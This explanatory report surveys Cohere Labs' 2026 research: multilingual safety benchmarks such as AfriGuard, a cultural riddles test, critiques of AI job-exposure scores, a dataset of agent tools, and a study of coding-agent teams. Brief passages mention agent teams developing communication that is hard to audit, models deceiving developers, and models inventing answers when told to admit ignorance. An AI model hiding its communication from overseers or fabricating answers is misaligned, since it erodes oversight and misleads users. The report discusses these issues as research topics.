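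These results may well be biased towards Tiny Aya, because the team used Command A to judge whether responses were safe, and Command A had also written much of Tiny Aya's safety training data. The regional variants were also less safe than the global one. Tiny Aya Earth, the variant for Africa and West Asia, scored 77.5% in its worst language, below Gemma's 79.9%. Merging had raised its safety, but not to the level of the global model.

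### AfriGuard

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of safety in African languages, came out in October 2026. It covered Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with English for comparison. The lab lists the paper among its publications, but several universities and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, did most of the work. Julia Kreutzer, a senior author of Tiny Aya, was the only one of the 23 authors from Cohere Labs. The lab also gave the team access to Aya models through a Catalyst Grant.

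The team first drew up ten categories of harm, based on existing benchmarks, companies' policies and the advice of two specialists in African AI governance. It then had xAI's Grok 3 write about 500 scenarios for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Other models had lacked information about current conditions in these countries or had refused to write about sensitive subjects. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts, or about 2,000 prompts per language. Because the harmless and harmful prompts share a scenario, a model can't pass by reacting to a sensitive topic and has to recognise what the user wants. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and reviewers corrected the machine translations.

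Azime and colleagues began with guardrail models, small systems that screen prompts before they reach a chatbot. Nearly half scored 53.1 or less on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Guessing would score about 50. Some let harmful prompts through, while others flagged harmless ones. General-purpose chat models mostly did better, and the best open one, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, reached 90.6. Naming the type of harm was much harder, and no model reached 60.

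The team also gave the prompts to ten chat models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the responses out of 100 on safety and on language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
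| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The smaller models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". A test that only counts harmful answers would rate such a model as safe, but the model might become dangerous as its grammar improved. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) contains a similar warning that tests based on refusal often count basic grammatical failure as safety.

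Tiny Aya's 49.0 is not directly comparable to the 94% safe rate that the lab had reported for Swahili, because AfriGuard includes harmless requests, which a good model should answer, and its judge also considered how well a model refused. AfriGuard also covers two languages, Oromo and Twi, that Tiny Aya does not support. Tiny Aya did fairly well for its size, but the drop of 30 points from English shows that the lab has narrowed the language gap in safety without closing it.

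Training can narrow the gap. When the team fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth on AfriGuard's prompts and responses, its F1 score for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, and proper refusals replaced many of the garbled answers. The team also trained a guardrail model with only 270 million parameters that could compete with much larger ones. It did not repeat these training runs with different random seeds, so the exact gains are uncertain. The judge also came from the same company as the top-scoring model, which is another weakness, although people checked a sample of its grades.

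Kreutzer is thus a named author on a paper that exposed a weakness in a model she helped make. This is better evidence of the lab's candour than the Chatbot Arena audit, though less was at stake than with a commercial model. Cohere's product menu doesn't list Tiny Aya.

### Cultural context

A model can be fluent in a language and still miss what its speakers mean. *CulturalRiddles*, also from October 2026, was a project of the lab's open science community. Its authors include Fadaee and Kreutzer, and Kreutzer was the principal senior adviser. Over six months, 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. In one German riddle, the solver has to name "the German 9/11". This requires reading the date in the German order, as 9 November, and knowing that Germans call it the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate.

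*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on riddles, and native speakers graded more than half of the answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.4% correct. But no model answered more than 22% of the riddles correctly for the Lumasaba community of Uganda or the Mongondow community of Indonesia. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap with high-resource communities, so language was not the main obstacle.

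The regional variants of Tiny Aya showed no significant advantage in their own regions, but no model of 8 billion parameters or fewer got more than 10.4% right overall, and differences are hard to detect when every score is so low. The result still suggests that regional training taught these models more about languages than about the places where people speak them.

On 27 May 2026, Cohere itself announced a project in this area with Mila, the Montreal AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. They plan to study how well models handle Quebec French and its cultural setting. Mila (2026) said its researchers would work with "Cohere's technical teams". The announcement quotes Pineau but does not mention Cohere Labs, and it gives no budget or timetable. It presents the work as a way to help businesses and public bodies adopt AI, so the project is more closely tied to Cohere's sales than the riddles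 are.

### Safety beyond language coverage

The primers, the survey, Tiny Aya's safety tests and AfriGuard all deal with language coverage. Of the five papers from October 2026 on Cohere Labs' list, only AfriGuard is mainly about safety. In most of this work, "safety" means that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. This matters for the many people who use AI in languages other than English, but it is only one part of alignment. None of these papers studies whether a model might deceive its developers or pursue goals they did not intend.

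Some of the community's research relates to other alignment problems. The volunteers' study of bias in models' written reasoning tested, in effect, whether people can trust that reasoning as a guide to what a model will do. *CulturalRiddles* also tested a form of honesty, by telling models in the prompt to say "I don't know" when they did not know. They did so in only 0.8% of the responses graded by people or fixed rules, while 24% were inventions or unrelated to the riddle.

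Members of the community also run a group on safety and alignment. In 2024 it met every two weeks and was open to anyone with a basic knowledge of machine learning. C4AI's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists topics including goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The group's stated aim was to give members a high-level understanding of these subjects. As with the community's other projects, the topics reflect members' interests more than the lab's research agenda. The group continued after the renaming and appears among the current programmes on Cohere Labs' *This is where all the magic happens*.

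## Research on agents and on the future of work

By December 2025, about three months after Hooker left, the lab was recruiting an economist for a one-year fellowship to study how AI affects productivity, inequality, skills and the way companies organise work. Cohere's advertisement, *Research Fellow (1-Year)*, described the role as "designed for economists, not engineers" and offered "scholarly independence".

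The advertisement is the earliest sign of a programme called Future(s) of Work. The lab has not said when the programme began. Cohere Labs says a "multidisciplinary team" is studying AI's effect on labour and how to make work more meaningful. By late 2026 the research menu on Cohere's website listed only two subjects, Future(s) of Work and Aya.

Four people from the lab wrote a report for the programme in June 2026: Campbell Lund, Zanele Munyikwa, Thomas Euyang and Fadaee, the head of the lab. Lund, a research scholar, has a background in computer science and AI ethics and is interested in who gets left out of technical accounts of the future of work, according to her Cohere profile, *Campbell Lund*. Munyikwa is an economist whose doctorate dealt with AI's effect on knowledge workers, according to MIT IDE's *Zanele Munyikwa*.

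### How an exposure score works

In that report, *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) examine the scores that much of the debate about AI and jobs relies on. An exposure score estimates how many of an occupation's tasks an AI system could perform or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI.

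Eloundou's team started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human judges and a language model rated the tasks, counting a task as exposed if a language model tool would at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. The team then combined the ratings for each occupation.

The table illustrates the method with an invented occupation, a museum bookings clerk. The ratings are invented too.

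| Task | Exposed? | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer routine emails about bookings | Yes | 4 |
| Draft the weekly schedule of visits | Yes | 3 |
| Summarise visitors' feedback | Yes | 2 |
| Translate notices for foreign groups | Yes | 2 |
| Greet school groups | No | 5 |
| Lead groups through the building | No | 5 |
| Calm upset visitors | No | 4 |
| Check the fire exits | No | 4 |
| Train new volunteers | No | 4 |
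| Set up chairs | No | 3 |

On a simple count, four of the ten tasks are exposed, so the score is 40%. Some researchers give the more important tasks more weight. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, does this with O\*NET's own importance ratings. The score is then

*E* = Σ*wᵢeᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is a task's importance and *eᵢ* is 1 if the task is exposed and 0 if it isn't. For the clerk this gives 11/36, or 31%.

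Neither number predicts how much of the clerk's work will disappear. If the four exposed tasks take up two hours of an eight-hour day, halving that time saves one hour. The museum might cut the clerk's hours, but it might also take more bookings or never buy the software.

Eloundou's team estimated that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, and that 19% have at least half exposed. The 80% therefore includes people for whom a language model could speed up only one task in ten.

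### Why the limits compound

The scores describe what a model from early 2023 could do. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models have since improved by 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but the percentage means little by itself because the index has no natural zero. Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico (2026), cited in the report, provide better evidence that the scores are fragile. They applied the 2023 method with three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Since the models are of roughly the same generation, most of that gap probably comes from differences in how they process the instructions, not from progress in AI. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

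*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) makes a related objection, arguing that policymakers should reject exposure scores that rest only on what a language model learned in training. When researchers gave the models news, academic papers and workplace descriptions to read before scoring jobs, the scores became more stable and closer to observed AI use.

The scores also depend on O\*NET, an American list of occupations. A study of AI chatbots in Denmark had to leave out occupations with no clear equivalent in the international classification, and a British study had to assume which occupations matched. O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labour AI companies rely on and often buy from poorer countries. A list of tasks also can't easily capture judgement, trust or the order in which people do things. Eloundou's team had warned that their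 analysis would be largely invalid if tasks describe most jobs poorly.

Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound. Suppose a ministry in Ghana used the American clerk's score to plan retraining in 2026. Rating the tasks again with a newer model would update the score, but a Ghanaian clerk may not do those tasks. A Ghanaian task list would fix that but still leave out knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which schools always need a reminder. So fixing one fault doesn't make the score reliable. However, Lund and colleagues have not measured the combined error, and some faults could offset each other. Ratings from an old model understate what AI can do now, while a list of separate tasks may overstate how much of a job AI can take over.

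### Use in policy, and the lab's proposals

According to *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap*, a Cohere Labs post published with the report, the IMF and the European Parliament have cited the 80% estimate, and US Senate proposals have referred to it. The post doesn't identify the proposals. The report maps a sample of later studies by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. One of these, from the Brookings Institution, cites only two other studies that used the scores, so its readers are a step further from the original caveats.

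This is good evidence that the scores have spread, but neither the report nor the post traces a particular policy to them. The harm to policymaking that the lab warns of is plausible but unproven.

The report also describes newer ways to measure AI's effect on work. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2025) found that exposure scores from different studies often barely agree, and that a combination of five scores predicts unemployment risk much better than any one alone. Yijia Shao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and found some that AI could do but workers want to keep. Sam Manning and colleagues (2026) found that people in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, so a high score does not necessarily mean a worker is vulnerable.

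Studies of actual job losses have reached different results. Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee (2025) updated their exposure scores as AI improved and found that a 10-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in employment. Anthropic, which measured exposure partly by how people use AI, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it saw signs that hiring of younger workers had slowed. Employment can fall without a matching rise in unemployment if people stop looking for work, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of exposure measure probably matters too.

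Lund and colleagues want governments to treat exposure scores as one signal among several, involve workers in decisions and prepare for more than one outcome. They favour policies worth having whatever effect AI has, such as stronger worker protections, and plans with agreed triggers for action. They ask researchers for measures that keep pace with AI, cover other countries and include workers' knowledge. These proposals are sensible but general. For example, the report recommends triggers but doesn't specify any, when it could have proposed a given fall in entry-level hiring.

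### The Agentic Task Ecosystem

The lab's next study used a different kind of evidence, the tools that developers publish for AI agents. The lab described the dataset in Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* on 3 September 2026, and the paper *The Agentic Task Ecosystem* followed on 8 October, according to Cohere Labs.

An agent needs a common way to connect to most of these tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that provides one. A developer sets up a server that offers one or more tools, each with a short description, and an agent can then call them to do things like search a database or schedule a meeting. In May 2026 the team collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers listed in seven public directories, counting each server once.

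The team matched each tool to the closest task in O\*NET and had a language model judge whether the tool could carry out that task from start to finish. Tools that only inform a person, or handle one step while a person coordinates the rest, did not count. In the invented clerk's job, a tool that looks up a school's phone number would not count, but one that fully handles a routine email enquiry might.

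Only 2.6% of the tools, about 18,000, passed. They covered 1,380 tasks, about 15% of those in O\*NET that software could perform. Coverage was very uneven. Graphic designers had tools for 11 of their 15 software-performable tasks, but more than a thousand of those tools matched a single task, generating new images. The team found no matching tools for 419 of the 923 occupations.

Most of the remaining tools did familiar work that O\*NET divides differently. Many handled a small part of a task listed in O\*NET, and others combined several tasks. Some existed only to keep agents running, for example by managing their identities. The team sorted the unmatched tools into categories, and about 3% of these categories described work with no counterpart in O\*NET. Most of that work involved managing agents, such as assessing whether one can be trusted.

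The lab calls 2.6% a minimum because it could not see the tools that companies build for themselves. But these private tools would add to the total as well as to the matches, so including them would raise the percentage only if they passed the test more often than public ones. The lab thinks private tools are more likely to do the back-office work that O\*NET describes, which is plausible. However, the language model may have wrongly passed some tools, which would make 2.6% too high.

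The results gave the 2023 exposure scores some support. Across 178 occupations with enough tools to analyse, the scores correlated with tool coverage at 0.54. But both measures use O\*NET's task lists, so they are less independent than the lab suggests. The scores also did not predict which part of a job the tools covered.

Which tasks tools take over can matter more than how much of a job they cover. When offices computerised, accounting clerks and inventory clerks had similar shares of their work exposed, but accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. The lab therefore calculated how the average expertise required by a job's tasks would change if tools took over the ones matched to them. In legal, sales and production jobs, tools mostly covered routine tasks, so the remaining work would require more expertise. In computing and healthcare, tools covered more of the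 specialised work, which would leave people the more routine tasks. The computing result is based on 30 occupations and the healthcare result on only five.

The lab says clearly that it measured the supply of tools, not their adoption or economic impact. A published tool may have no users, and a thousand image-making tools may all be attempts at the same product. An earlier study of MCP tools, which the lab cites, found that software and IT work accounted for 67% of tools but 90% of downloads, so downloads were more concentrated in that field than supply was. To estimate job losses, researchers would also need to know whether employers had installed the tools, whether the tools worked reliably, and whether the employers had then hired fewer people or produced more. The 419 occupations without a match are not necessarily safe from automation, because companies may have private tools for them.

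### Teams of coding agents

The coding-agent paper of 12 October is a more conventional machine learning study. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied when a programming job is worth dividing among several agents. Four of the six authors, including Fadaee, list the lab as their affiliation. The other two list the company, and one of them has since left.

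A lead agent received the job, gave parts of it to worker agents and combined their results. The researchers varied which model filled each role, how many workers there were, and whether the workers helped with planning, writing code or checking it. Most of the experiments used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the agent's score, or reward.

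The main experiments used three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheaper Terra and the much cheaper Luna, whose tokens cost between a seventeenth and a twentieth as much as Sol's. The table gives averages over three runs, with the lead waiting for its workers to finish. Its last column shows efficiency,

η = (*R*_team − *R*_solo) / (*C*_team − *C*_solo)

where *R* is reward and *C* is cost. The comparison is with a single Sol agent that had detailed instructions, and one point is 0.01 of reward.

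| Set-up | Reward | Points gained per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|
| One Sol agent, brief instructions | 0.521 | |
| One Sol agent, detailed instructions | 0.577 | |
| Sol team, brief instructions | 0.618 | |
| Sol team, workers help at every stage | 0.631 | 1.4 |
| Sol team, workers only plan | 0.634 | 3.8 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers only plan | 0.601 | 51.0 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers only write code | 0.564 | −12.0 |

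Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The workers were most useful before anyone wrote code, when they could try out different parts of the original program at the same time. A team whose workers only planned did as well as one whose workers helped throughout, at half the cost. Luna workers planned very efficiently, though the gain was less than half as large as with Sol workers. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

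Adding planners kept improving the results. A Sol lead with sixteen Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents and cost 70% less, though this was a single run. Adding coders and checkers stopped helping beyond four. Letting the agents message each other didn't improve the results, and made the all-Luna teams worse.

Samway and colleagues say they did not match the budgets of teams and single agents, and η measures only the reward gained per extra dollar. A single agent with several times the money could think for longer or make several attempts and submit the best, and the paper doesn't show whether a team would beat it. Detailed instructions alone raised the single agent's reward by 5.6 points, about as much as adding a team did after that.

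The advantage of planning may not carry over to other work. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the outline of each program, workers helped most by writing code. The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated without detailed instructions, and teams of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about twice as much as a single agent and did no better.

The paper warns that a team may misbehave even if each agent is aligned, that errors can spread when agents delegate, and that agents may develop ways of communicating that people find hard to audit. It does not test safety and leaves these problems to future research.

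### The product and its effects

Cohere has a commercial interest in this research. It released North, its agent platform, widely in August 2025. CP24 (2025) reported that the platform can summarise meetings, answer customers' questions and draft financial reports. Cohere also offers North Mini Code, which it describes as an "agentic coding model".

The coding paper most strongly supports the view that the lab's research is following Cohere's products. Pineau had said that she wanted research on networks of agents, and anyone who sells or buys agents needs to know when extra ones are worth the money. But the team tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none from Cohere. The poor results from cheap coding models are also awkward for Cohere, which has its own small coding model, North Mini Code, to promote, though that model might have done better than Luna.

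The exposure report partly supports the opposite view, that the lab is scrutinising how products like North affect workers. It cites trade union proposals and an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that companies' incentives push AI too far towards automation. Its call for stronger worker protections may not please Cohere's customers. But it mainly criticises how people use a paper led by a competitor, and its conclusion that the 80% figure does not forecast job losses suits a company that sells automation. Lund and colleagues also thank Pineau, the company's chief AI officer, for reviewing the report.

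The Agentic Task Ecosystem comes closest to testing the company's case for agents. Nick Frosst, Cohere's co-founder, told CP24 that North was for computer work "you would rather not do". But the lab compared published tools with a survey covering 65 occupations and found that developers had built what experts thought feasible, with no relation to what workers wanted automated. That result covers public tools across the industry and may not hold for North. The data could help Cohere find occupations that competitors have neglected.

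None of the three studies uses data from North. Anthropic has studied how people use its own models at work. A similar study of North could show whether customers automate the tasks their employees want to give up, and whether those customers then hire fewer people. The lab would probably need customers' permission, because North runs inside their systems.
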